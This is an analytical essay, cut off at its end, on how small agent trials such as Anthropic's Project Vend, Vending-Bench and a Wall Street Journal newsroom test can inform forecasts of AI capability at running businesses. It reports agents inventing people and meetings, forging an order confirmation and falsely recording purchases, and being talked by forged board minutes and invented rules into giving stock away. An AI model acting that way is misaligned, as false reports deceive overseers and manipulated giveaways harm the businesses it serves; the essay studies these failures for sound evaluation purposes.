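# Using red-teaming and small agent trials to forecast AI capability at autonomous business tasks

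## What is a small business trial, and what is it meant to predict?

A small business trial is a test in which a language model runs a business, or a recognisable part of one, for a limited time while evaluators track how it does. Some trials are simulated, while others involve real stock, customers and money. The businesses are small, such as a vending machine, an office snack shop or a café. The evidence is limited because evaluators can usually manage only a few runs, at one or two sites, over weeks or months.

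AI companies and independent evaluators began publishing such trials in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that year, describes an office shop run by the company's model Claude. It explains that a model's economic usefulness depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without a person stepping in, and that a small vending business is a reasonable first test of that. The larger hope is that these trials can help predict what later models will do. If a model can keep a fridge stocked at a profit this year, perhaps its successors will handle purchasing, sales, staffing or management for a whole organisation, and a cheap trial now would give some warning.

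### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that lets the model act. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which presents a simulated vending business, describes the simplest kind of agent as a loop: the model calls a tool, such as email or web search, reads the result, and chooses its next call to further its objective. The software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and any supervising agents, is the scaffold, sometimes called a harness.

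Results depend a good deal on the scaffold, because a model can only take into account a limited amount of text at one time (its context window), and weeks of shopkeeping generate far more than fits. In most of Backlund and Petersson's experiments, the agent had only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or a piece of one), plus a scratchpad and two databases for notes. An agent that fails to write down an order, or never rereads the note, may well order the same goods twice.

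A trial therefore measures a model and its scaffold working together, a point made explicitly in Anthropic's January 2026 engineering guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In one of the guide's examples, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher at the company found faulty grading and ambiguous tasks. After these were fixed and the scaffold was replaced with a less restrictive one, the same model scored 95%. The guide doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the repairs.

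### Why running a business differs from answering questions

Early tests of language models mostly posed separate questions with known answers, so a wrong answer to one question did not affect the next. In a business, earlier decisions affect later ones. An agent that orders too much stock in January has less cash in February, and may not find out that the order was a mistake until March.

Several simulations from 2026 are designed to include this difficulty. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a startup for a simulated year. The agent has to manage employees and choose contracts, while some clients act in bad faith and the payroll keeps growing whether or not the contracts were good ones. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) hides the true cost of products and the demand for them, so the agent has to discover both by searching and haggling. In *CoffeeBench* (2026),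 six agents act as the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Each tries to maximise its own income, so a good price for one firm reduces another's income.

These problems get worse as a trial gets longer. Suppose an agent takes the right action 999 times in 1,000. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, and over 5,000 steps it is below 1%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, which isn't true of real errors. An agent running a shop can notice a wrong price and correct it, but a false belief about a delivery can lead to many more errors, as the agent tries to stock shelves with goods that haven't arrived. Evaluators use the term "long-term coherence" for the ability to keep to a sensible plan over thousands of steps.

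In *CEO-Bench*, a simulation of 500 days at a startup, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) argue that short, isolated tasks leave the relevant skills largely untested, including acquiring information from noisy sources, adapting when the world changes, and coordinating many activities toward one goal. An agent could write excellent supplier emails and still have none of these skills.

### Kinds of test, from office tasks to public shops

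The least realistic tests set single office tasks, such as drafting a document or analysing a spreadsheet. Evaluators can cheaply give hundreds of these tasks to every new model under identical conditions and compare the results, but the tests leave out everything that happens between tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, add that scores on such tests can be too high or too low. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, so scores can overstate a model's ability. But an agent may also fail because a CAPTCHA blocked it, which is weak evidence about its ability to do the work.

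In a simulated business, time passes and the agent's decisions have consequences. A Vending-Bench run takes five to ten hours of computing and about 25 million tokens, so a handful of runs per model is practical. Backlund and Petersson did five, and He and colleagues did three for each of 12 models. Runs can be highly repeatable. In E-Commerce Bench, only the agent's conduct and the wording of some machine-written messages vary between runs. The drawback is that the customers are formulas. *Business Arena* (2026), another simulated marketplace, describes a trade-off between realism and ease of evaluation, because real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action, but simplifying them removes much of what makes business hard.

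A real shop with colleagues as customers is a step closer to real business conditions. Project Vend had real snacks and real buyers, but the setting was partly staged. Andon Labs, the evaluation company that helped to run it, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. The customers were Anthropic employees, who tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. A trial like this needs weeks of staff attention, and nobody can repeat it with the same customers in the same mood.

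Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of businesses open to the public, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, where the customers and the losses are real. These trials are the most realistic and the hardest to repeat. In a 2026 talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson said that when the company replaced the model running the café, the new model seemed to do better. But the old one had faced the burst of press attention at the opening, so the two had not really done the same job. Petersson calls this the "N equals one problem". Andon Labs is experimenting with a compromise, in which it copies the history of a real business up to some moment and then simulates many continuations.

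Kapoor and colleagues surveyed real-world trials of agents, in software as well as business, and found reported costs from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was. In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Only $25 of that was spent on building and submitting the app. The rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

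### Red teams, capability and robustness

A red team is a group of people who try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the practice as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, warns regulators who use the term for every kind of testing that red-teaming is only one phase and can't replace the others.

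Red teams mostly test robustness rather than capability. Robustness is the extent to which good performance survives pressure, deception or unusual conditions. For example, a new shop assistant might balance the till perfectly on a quiet day but give a refund to anyone who shouts. The assistant has the capability to run the till but lacks robustness.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under disturbed conditions by its success rate under normal ones, with a ceiling of 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% when the instructions are reworded would score 0.75. They tested 15 models released over 24 months. Most coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Overall reliability, which combines robustness with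 consistency between runs and an agent's ability to predict its own failures, improved only slightly over the period even though accuracy rose a lot. This is a reason not to infer robustness from a capability trend. The tests covered accidental disturbances and not deliberate attacks, so they give only indirect evidence about how a model would handle a customer determined to manipulate it.

### From a run to a forecast

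Getting from one shop to a claim about future organisations takes several steps of reasoning. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed treating the interpretation of any test score as a series of inferences, each in need of its own evidence, and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt the idea to machine learning. Their schema is M(F) ∧ A → I: measurements M on a set of models F support an inference I only in combination with assumptions A. For business trials the series has four links:

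run → score → estimate of ability → trend across models → forecast about an organisational function

**Run to score.** This step assumes that the score reflects what the agent did, not faults in the test or unrecorded help from people. That assumption fails more often than one might expect. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service test because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Business trials usually score money, but someone still has to choose what counts. Vending-Bench values unsold stock at its wholesale price, so buying drinks nobody wants doesn't lower an agent's score.

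The link from **score to ability** assumes that there were enough runs to rule out luck, that they fairly sample the situations in question, and that the test exercises the ability it names. The last assumption is called construct validity, which means that a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) illustrates the problem with a point from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats success at predicting real-world performance as one kind of evidence for construct validity, and it's the kind that matters most for forecasting. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all.

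An estimate of ability also needs a baseline, the result of a person or a simple rule on the same task. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a profit of $400 is good or bad. Vending-Bench has a human baseline, but it comes from one person who played once, for five hours, so it is only a rough standard for judging an agent's score.

To fit a trend to results from successive models, a forecaster has to assume that the measure stayed the same while the models changed. A better scaffold, or training on similar tasks, can break that assumption. Trends also become less reliable when a test saturates, meaning that models solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's guide notes that near this point a large gain in ability shows up as a small gain in score, so ability appears to level off when it hasn't.

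There is decent evidence that these problems affect the order of models less than the spacing between them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) audited a capability scale built from many AI benchmarks and found that six of the nine it could check behaved differently for models of different release years. Removing the suspect benchmarks changed the spacing between models but not their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka report a similar pattern for ImageNet, an image-recognition test. When researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. The order may be enough for a company choosing which model to buy, but a forecaster needs the spacing, because the date at which a trend line crosses a threshold depends on how steep the line is.

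The final step, from trend to forecast, assumes that progress continues at roughly its past pace and that the job in a real organisation demands what the trial measured. The second assumption concerns external validity, which *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes as whether a capability seen in a test carries over to the setting where people intend to use the agent. Legal research offers a warning, because vendors advertised certain AI tools as free of invented content based on how they had built them, and a later evaluation found invented content in responses to more than 17% of queries.

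Kane held that a chain of reasoning is as strong as its weakest link, so a hundred more simulated runs would firm up the estimate of ability but would not strengthen the step from the simulation to a real purchasing department. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that even sound links may fail to form a chain. One study might establish how well a bare model runs a simulated shop, and another how well a commercial product performs when an experienced buyer checks its orders. Both findings can be right and still not connect, because they concern different systems under different conditions. Reynolds argues that two findings must match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or separate evidence must bridge the gap.

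### What a checkable forecast has to specify

Anthropic concluded from its office shop that "AI middle-managers are plausibly on the horizon", mainly because better scaffolds and better models could fix many of the failures it had seen. It also hinted at a standard, remarking that an AI would only need to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases. But Anthropic gave no date and didn't specify which parts of a middle manager's job it meant, so it's hard to imagine an event that would prove the prediction wrong.

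A forecast can be checked only if it names the function, the standard of performance, the amount of human help and the date. Human help is the easiest of these to leave vague. The agent in Kapoor and colleagues' App Store trial needed five interventions. Four stemmed from Apple's rules, the researchers' safeguards or a software crash, and one from the agent's failure to find login details it already had. The agent needed help once or five times, depending on which interventions a reader counts, and the researchers concede that blaming the crash on infrastructure was a judgement call.

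For example, a usable forecast might be that by the end of 2028, an agent will do all the purchasing for a grocer with ten staff for six months, at no greater total cost and with no more empty shelves than a human buyer, while a person steps in at most once a week. Under Reynolds's criteria, the forecast would need to be more precise about whether one grocer's success is enough or whether most grocers who try it have to succeed.

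## What happened when an AI agent ran an office shop?

Anthropic's remark about AI middle managers came from a trial in early 2025, in which its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic published the results that June, and in December it reported on a second phase with newer models and much more software. The shop lost money in the first phase and was mostly making money by the end of the second. To use that improvement as evidence about later models, a forecaster needs to know what caused it.

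### Phase one: a fridge and an iPad

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Staff called the agent Claudius, to tell it apart from ordinary uses of Claude. Its instructions were to act as the owner of a vending machine and earn a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The instructions also included the rough capacity of the machine (ten products per slot) and the storeroom (30 of each product), with a warning not to order much more than that.

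Anthropic let the agent search the web, send emails, keep notes, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, the company's chat system. Andon Labs did the physical work, such as filling the fridge, and secretly played the wholesaler, so it also received the agent's emails to suppliers.

Andon Labs also protected the shop from some of the agent's mistakes. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a podcast interview with the company's founders, Axel Backlund said that the agent's bank account was an entry in Andon Labs' own database and that a person was always involved in large purchases. The founders were lenient about what they let through, but Lukas Petersson recalled that they blocked an email in which an agent offered someone at MIT up to $1 million for state-of-the-art language-processing algorithms to put in its vending machine. The results of phase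 one therefore leave out some of the damage an unsupervised agent might have done.

The first version took about three days to build. The founders said in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, that they had reused almost all the code of their Vending-Bench simulation and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. They expected the agent to study which snacks sold and experiment with new ones. Instead, customers found they could ask it for almost anything, and it became something like a personal shopper.

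The agent handled employees' requests quite well. When one employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. Another suggested taking advance orders for unusual items, and the agent announced a "Custom Concierge" service. It also refused requests for dangerous goods.

Claudius was much worse at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, giving up a profit of about $85. It sold Coke Zero for $3 a can beside a staff fridge stocked with the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, went from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

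The steepest loss came from cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. An employee jokingly asked for one, and many colleagues then wanted one too. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and sold them for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* article, that cube sales on a single day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%.

Discounts made things worse. The agent gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, then let other customers use the codes to lower prices it had already quoted. Lewis-Kraus mentions one worker who got 100% off. The agent also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate were 99% of its customers. With that discount, a snack that costs the shop $2.40 and is listed at $3 sells for $2.25, a loss of 15 cents. When that employee questioned the policy, the agent agreed that this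 was an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

That relapse is more worrying than any single bad price, because the agent could explain what was wrong with its policy but still returned to it the following week. Petersson described a similar failure of judgement over budgets. One of the company's real-world agents tried to buy five items at about $500 each with roughly $1,600 in its account. When the system rejected the order, the agent bought three and was left with about $100.

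These customers may not be typical of an ordinary shop's. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that a shop at an AI laboratory is probably less realistic than the simulation, because AI researchers treat the agent as a mascot to play with. Backlund was less sure, because he expected people anywhere to meddle with an agent that had a chat window. Both may be right, in which case the phase-one losses are better evidence about shops that haggle by chat than about vending machines with fixed prices.

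### The identity episode

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. That night it wrote that it had signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

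The next morning, 1 April, the agent told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, and its notes soon recorded a meeting with security that had never taken place. According to the notes, someone had modified the agent to believe that it was human, as an April Fool's joke. The agent gave staff this explanation and went back to normal.

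Petersson said the episode lasted more than 36 hours. By his account, it began in the agent's exchange with Backlund, whose brief replies the agent called unprofessional, and spread to the conversations it was having with customers at the same time. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. The company notes that the setup was a little deceptive, since the agent was using Slack when its instructions had said email, but doesn't claim that this was the cause.

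The agent's recovery is as troubling for long-term coherence as its breakdown. The episode began when the agent made something up and ended when it made up something else, and no person or safeguard corrected its records in between. Because this was one episode in one shop, it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

### Phase two: more software and more agents

Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, without training either new model specially for shopkeeping. Most of the other changes addressed particular failures from the first phase. A customer database tracked customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The inventory system now showed what the shop had paid for each item, which made it easier to avoid selling below cost. The agent could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. It could also create payment links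 and collect the money before it ordered anything. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase.

Anthropic counts making the agent follow procedures among the changes that helped most. In phase one, the agent tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. New prompts told it to research both before replying. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

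In phase two, Andon Labs also ran several copies of the agent in parallel, each with the context for its own Slack thread and some shared memory, so that customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent had previously been jumping between perhaps ten threads, each about a different order.

The most ambitious addition was a second agent called Seymour Cash, the "CEO". Andon Labs wrote prompts that told it to put profit first, because Claudius kept saying yes to people who wanted things for free. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back to it. One of its messages set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, banned any price with a margin under 50%, and required the CEO's approval for all financial decisions. (The message also gave the revenue still needed as $12,287.25. By its own figures, the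 right answer was $12,350.80.)

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

Anthropic gives only the relative changes, so we can't tell whether the shop became less generous overall. The total it gave away could have stayed the same. Suppose every item sells for $10, and that before the CEO arrived the shop gave 100 discounts of 25% and ten full refunds. The discounts would have cost $250 and the refunds $100, for a total of $350. If discounts then fell to 20 and refunds rose to 30, the discounts would cost $50 and the refunds $300, which is still $350. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

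According to Backlund, Cash would start out strict, then agree to an exception after Claudius described a customer's difficult situation. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius, the agent it supervised. When left alone overnight, they sometimes drifted into exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", though stronger prompts eventually stopped this.

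A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Anthropic considers it a better addition than the CEO, partly because it had a distinct job and let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, a news report with figures read off Anthropic's charts, puts the margin on the bestselling stress ball at over 40%. Branded hats lost about 50% each, despite Cash's rule about margins.

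By December 2025 the business had two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. The Decoder describes heavy losses in April and May and steady weekly profits from October onwards. The agents still needed a lot of human support. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from awkward situations with customers, including those that staff and *Wall Street Journal* reporters created on purpose. Anthropic doesn't say how much staff time this took or compare the shop's results with those of a human manager, so the profits show that the shop did better than before, but not that it was cheaper or better than one run by a person.

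### What caused the improvement?

Over a few months, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, tools, prompts, division of labour between agents and number of locations. They adjusted the setup throughout, and Anthropic warns that the phases had no clear boundary between them. The staff who bought from the shop had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not changed. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit.

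The Decoder credits structure more than raw intelligence. Anthropic also praises procedures, but this is the judgement of people who watched the shop, not the result of a comparison. A better model could also explain the run of profitable weeks, which began just after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025.

A simple design would have helped to separate the two. It has two models and two scaffolds, and so four combinations:

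| | Phase-one scaffold | Phase-two scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** (Sonnet 3.7) | Lost money | No reported result |
| **New model** (Sonnet 4.0 or 4.5) | No reported result | Mostly profitable weeks |

Project Vend compares the top left of the table with the bottom right. Write P(model, scaffold) for the weekly profit of a combination. The total gain can then be split into two parts:

P(new, new) − P(old, old) = [P(new, new) − P(old, new)] + [P(old, new) − P(old, old)]

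The first bracket is the profit the new model adds once the better scaffold is in place, and the second is the profit the better scaffold adds to the old model. Both contain P(old, new), the profit that Sonnet 3.7 would have made with the customer database, the browser, the procedures and the other agents. Without that number, we know only the sum of the brackets.

How much of the improvement came from the new scaffold depends on how Sonnet 3.7 would have performed with it. In an invented example, the shop lost $100 a week in phase one and earned $200 a week in phase two, a gain of $300. If Sonnet 3.7 would have earned $150 a week with the new scaffold, the scaffold accounts for $250 of the gain and the change of model for $50. If it would have lost $50 a week, the scaffold accounts for $50 and the change of model for $250.

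The remaining combination, the new model with the old scaffold, matters because the effects of the two changes may not just add together. A browser helps more when the model can use it well. Suppose the shop would have lost $50 a week with either the new model and the old scaffold or the old model and the new scaffold. Each change alone would then be worth $50 a week, and the other $200 would come only from making both.

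A forecaster needs to know whether the scaffold or the model produced most of the improvement. If it was the scaffold, much of the gain came from engineers who had watched a particular shop fail and built tools to address its problems. The next model might then add little, and an agent running payroll or recruitment would need its own round of failures and repairs. If it was the model, later models should bring further gains without much extra engineering, perhaps in other business functions too.

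Anthropic had four machines in three cities, so it could have filled in part of the table. It could have given each machine a different combination and rotated the combinations every few weeks, so that none always had the friendliest office. The results would still have been noisy, because each combination would have had only a few weeks per site and customers remember how the last version treated them. Anthropic would also have had to keep running versions it expected to lose money, which would have been a lot to ask of staff who were enjoying the project.

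Simulations make this kind of control much easier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a later version of the simulated business, reports each model's average over five runs, with all models using the same simple scaffold. This isolates differences between models, but only for that scaffold. Backlund acknowledged to Latent Space that a model may suit a particular scaffold by luck.

The best evidence that the model itself mattered came after phase two. In the same interview, Backlund said the arrangement with a CEO works better now that the agents run on a more recent Sonnet model. Cash takes on new projects while Claudius handles daily requests, and Claudius needs a strict boss less because it is less inclined to quote prices that are too low. This is close to the comparison the original trial lacked, with a newer model in a similar organisation, but it isn't a clean one because other things had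 changed too, such as the agents being able to buy goods on Amazon themselves. Backlund also said Andon Labs hadn't explored different arrangements of agents enough.

Cash and Claudius still coordinated imperfectly. A few weeks before the interview, Cash told Claudius not to buy a certain item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout, and it completed the order before reading the message.

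### The prediction about middle managers

Anthropic acknowledged that phase one had not gone well and wrote that it wouldn't hire Claudius if it were going into the office vending business. But it also concluded that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon". The comparison with middle managers makes some sense, since people in the experiment followed an AI system's instructions about what to order and stock.

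The argument depended on how each failure could be fixed. Anthropic proposed better search tools to prevent careless pricing and a customer database to help Claudius keep track of customers. It suspected that Claudius gave discounts so freely because Claude had been trained to be a helpful assistant, and suggested stronger prompts and regular reviews of how the business was doing. In the longer term, developers might train a model by rewarding sound business decisions. General progress in reasoning and in handling long histories would help with the rest.

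Phase two supports part of this. Anthropic proposed several remedies in June and applied them, and the shop had improved by December. Nobody can tell which remedy caused the improvement, but a forecast that they would help together would have been correct. Showing an agent what it paid for its stock should also work in other businesses.

But the agent's eagerness to please persisted even with the most obvious remedy, a stern supervisor. Much of the generosity moved from discounts to refunds, and in December Anthropic still traced many of the shop's problems to the models' training to be helpful. The supervisor was also the closest thing in the project to an AI middle manager, and Anthropic rated it the least useful addition. It managed another copy of the same model rather than people, so this is weak evidence about managing staff, but it hardly strengthens the prediction.

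The identity episode fits the argument even less well, because nobody knows what caused it and so nobody can name a tool that would prevent it. Better models may stop doing such things, but hoping for that is different from having a fix.

The argument could also have been made after almost any failure in a month-long trial, because the failure can be put down to a missing tool or a model that isn't good enough yet. A shop that had lost twice as much could have supported the same prediction. Before giving its results, Anthropic explained that failure would suggest that managing a business through AI was not yet practical. The shop failed, but the forecast was still optimistic. The two positions are compatible, because AI could still become practical for this soon. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had said in advance how much each repair should help, and then tested the repairs one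 at a time.

Some faults sound easy to fix, such as false reports about orders. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that one agent assured a customer an order was on its way when it hadn't contacted the supplier. When Andon Labs asked for the order confirmation, the agent sent itself an email made to look like one and forwarded it as proof. A tool that checks each claim against a list of real orders ought to prevent this.

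In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, a *Fortune* report, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Petersson in June 2026 as doubting that humans could run the vending business much better than AI. Andon Labs also had an agent called Vendo take requests from about 25 of the magazine's journalists and buy supplies for the attendees of a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived only just in time. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel. Andon Labs had split Claudius into parallel copies the year before to deal with a similar problem.

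## What do red teams find that ordinary customers do not?

By the autumn of 2025, Anthropic's staff had spent months trying to trick the company's AI shopkeeper, and the novelty was wearing off. Anthropic wanted new attackers and a setting it didn't control, so it lent the agent to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters there could tell it anything they liked, and within days they had persuaded it to give away nearly everything it stocked. This is much better evidence of how the agent copes with people who want it to fail than of how it would serve ordinary customers.

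### Three weeks in a newsroom

Joanna Stern hosted the trial and describes it in The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The machine was a cabinet with a fridge bolted to it and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it and logged the contents by hand. The agent, again called Claudius, started with $1,000 and took requests on Slack.

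The trial began in mid-November and ran for three weeks. The newsroom tried both of Anthropic's set-ups in turn:

| | Phase-one set-up | Phase-two set-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| **Supervisor** | None | Seymour Cash, the "CEO" agent |
| **Purchases** | Stern had to approve each one | The agent could place orders of up to $80 alone |
| **Time in use** | About one week | About two weeks |
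| **Outcome** | Everything free | Everything free |

Claudius was strict at first, when only a handful of people were in the Slack channel. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them, Katherine Long, worked on the agent for hours, over more than 140 messages, until it announced a two-hour period in which everything would be free. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited a company rule that didn't exist, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. (The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may be why the article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.)

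Stern had to approve purchases under this set-up, so both the agent and a human let the PlayStation order through. But Stern was writing about the experiment and had little reason to block an entertaining order. A manager with a budget to protect might have been stricter.

The second set-up refused price cuts and special orders for a while. Long then forged a document describing the shop as a company whose mission included fun, and minutes of a meeting in which the board supposedly suspended Cash's authority and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Cash that the minutes looked fabricated. Cash demanded confirmation from named people at the newspaper and told Claudius not to act on the minutes without it. After the two agents discussed it further, Cash accepted the board's supposed decision anyway, and everything in the shop was free again.

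The agents had spotted the forgery, so they would probably have passed a test of whether a model can tell real minutes from fake ones, but they didn't stick to the right answer. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the context window had filled up with conversation, making it easier for the agent to lose track of its goals.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told The Wall Street Journal that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. He may be right, but the trial is a poor test of his claim. Both set-ups ended up giving snacks away, and the article doesn't report how many messages or hours the reporters needed to defeat the second. The newer agents also faced reporters who had already spent a week practising on the older one, so an improvement could have gone unnoticed. Graham added that the model had fewer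 guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers to users, which is another reason not to apply the result directly to a commercial product.

### Onions, wages and a disputed election

Anthropic's own staff had found different weaknesses during phase two. One engineer asked whether the shop would agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the market price was higher, and the customer would pay the shop if it was lower. At $0.80, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. Neither agent flagged a problem until another employee mentioned the law, and Cash then cancelled the plan.

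Another time, an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the CEO would have to approve the hire anyway.

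The new CEO agent, Cash, lost its post during a vote on what to call it. One employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius believed the claim. After someone suggested that the name should include Mihir's own, Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected as the actual CEO. The people overseeing the project had to step in and give the post back to Cash.

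Only the election clearly depended on someone telling the agent something false. An honest customer could have asked for the onion contract, and many human shopkeepers wouldn't know about the law either. An honest report of theft could have led to the same job offer. A red team's list of failures may therefore include some that ordinary customers would cause by accident, and those are likely to be more common in normal trading than failures that take 140 messages of persuasion.

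Anthropic added no new defences against manipulation for phase two. It found that the agent had become much better at good-faith business, but that staff who set out to exploit it could still do so easily.

### What one success proves

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes red-teaming as an "existence proof", which shows that a system can fail in a certain way, from red-teaming as a measurement of how often it fails. The newsroom trial is an existence proof that two supervised agents can fail to resist a forged board decision. It does not estimate how often a normal office would bankrupt its vending machine.

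The gap between the two can be very large. Let *h* be the share of customers who are hostile, *f*ₕ the chance that a hostile customer makes the agent fail, and *f*ₒ the chance that an ordinary one does. The overall chance of failure per customer is then

P = h · fₕ + (1 − h) · fₒ

Suppose hostile customers cause a failure in half of their visits and ordinary customers in one visit out of 1,000. The same agent would then fail in 50% of visits if every customer were hostile, as in a newsroom invited to break the machine, but in only about 0.2% if one customer in 500 were hostile. A red team helps estimate how often hostile customers succeed, but only those with its own level of skill and persistence. A business also needs to know what share of its customers are hostile and how often ordinary customers cause failures.

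Even when P is small, the losses can be large, because one success may affect every later sale. Barry's invented rule made the goods free for the whole newsroom. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, as common for agents. Rabanser and colleagues try to account for both frequency and severity with a safety score, equal to 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a disastrous violation (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. For most firms, the second agent is much worse. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare disasters.

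Researchers can also look for existence proofs on purpose. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, persistent memory, a chat server and control of their own computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper documents eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted, and counts at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, an agent gave a list of 124 emails to someone other than its owner. Shapira and colleagues explain that they weren't trying to estimate failure rates, since a single counterexample is enough to establish a vulnerability.

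No number of failed attacks can prove that every attack will fail. A long run of them puts an upper limit on how often the agent fails, but only against attacks like the ones people tried. When a red team's attacks slow down, the agent may have become robust, or the attackers may have run out of ideas or interest. At Anthropic, the staff's efforts had slowed before the shop went to the newsroom, but the agent proved unsafe within days.

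### Why red-team results rarely form a trend

Forecasters can extrapolate a trend from red-team results for successive models only if the attacks stay equally hard, which they rarely do.

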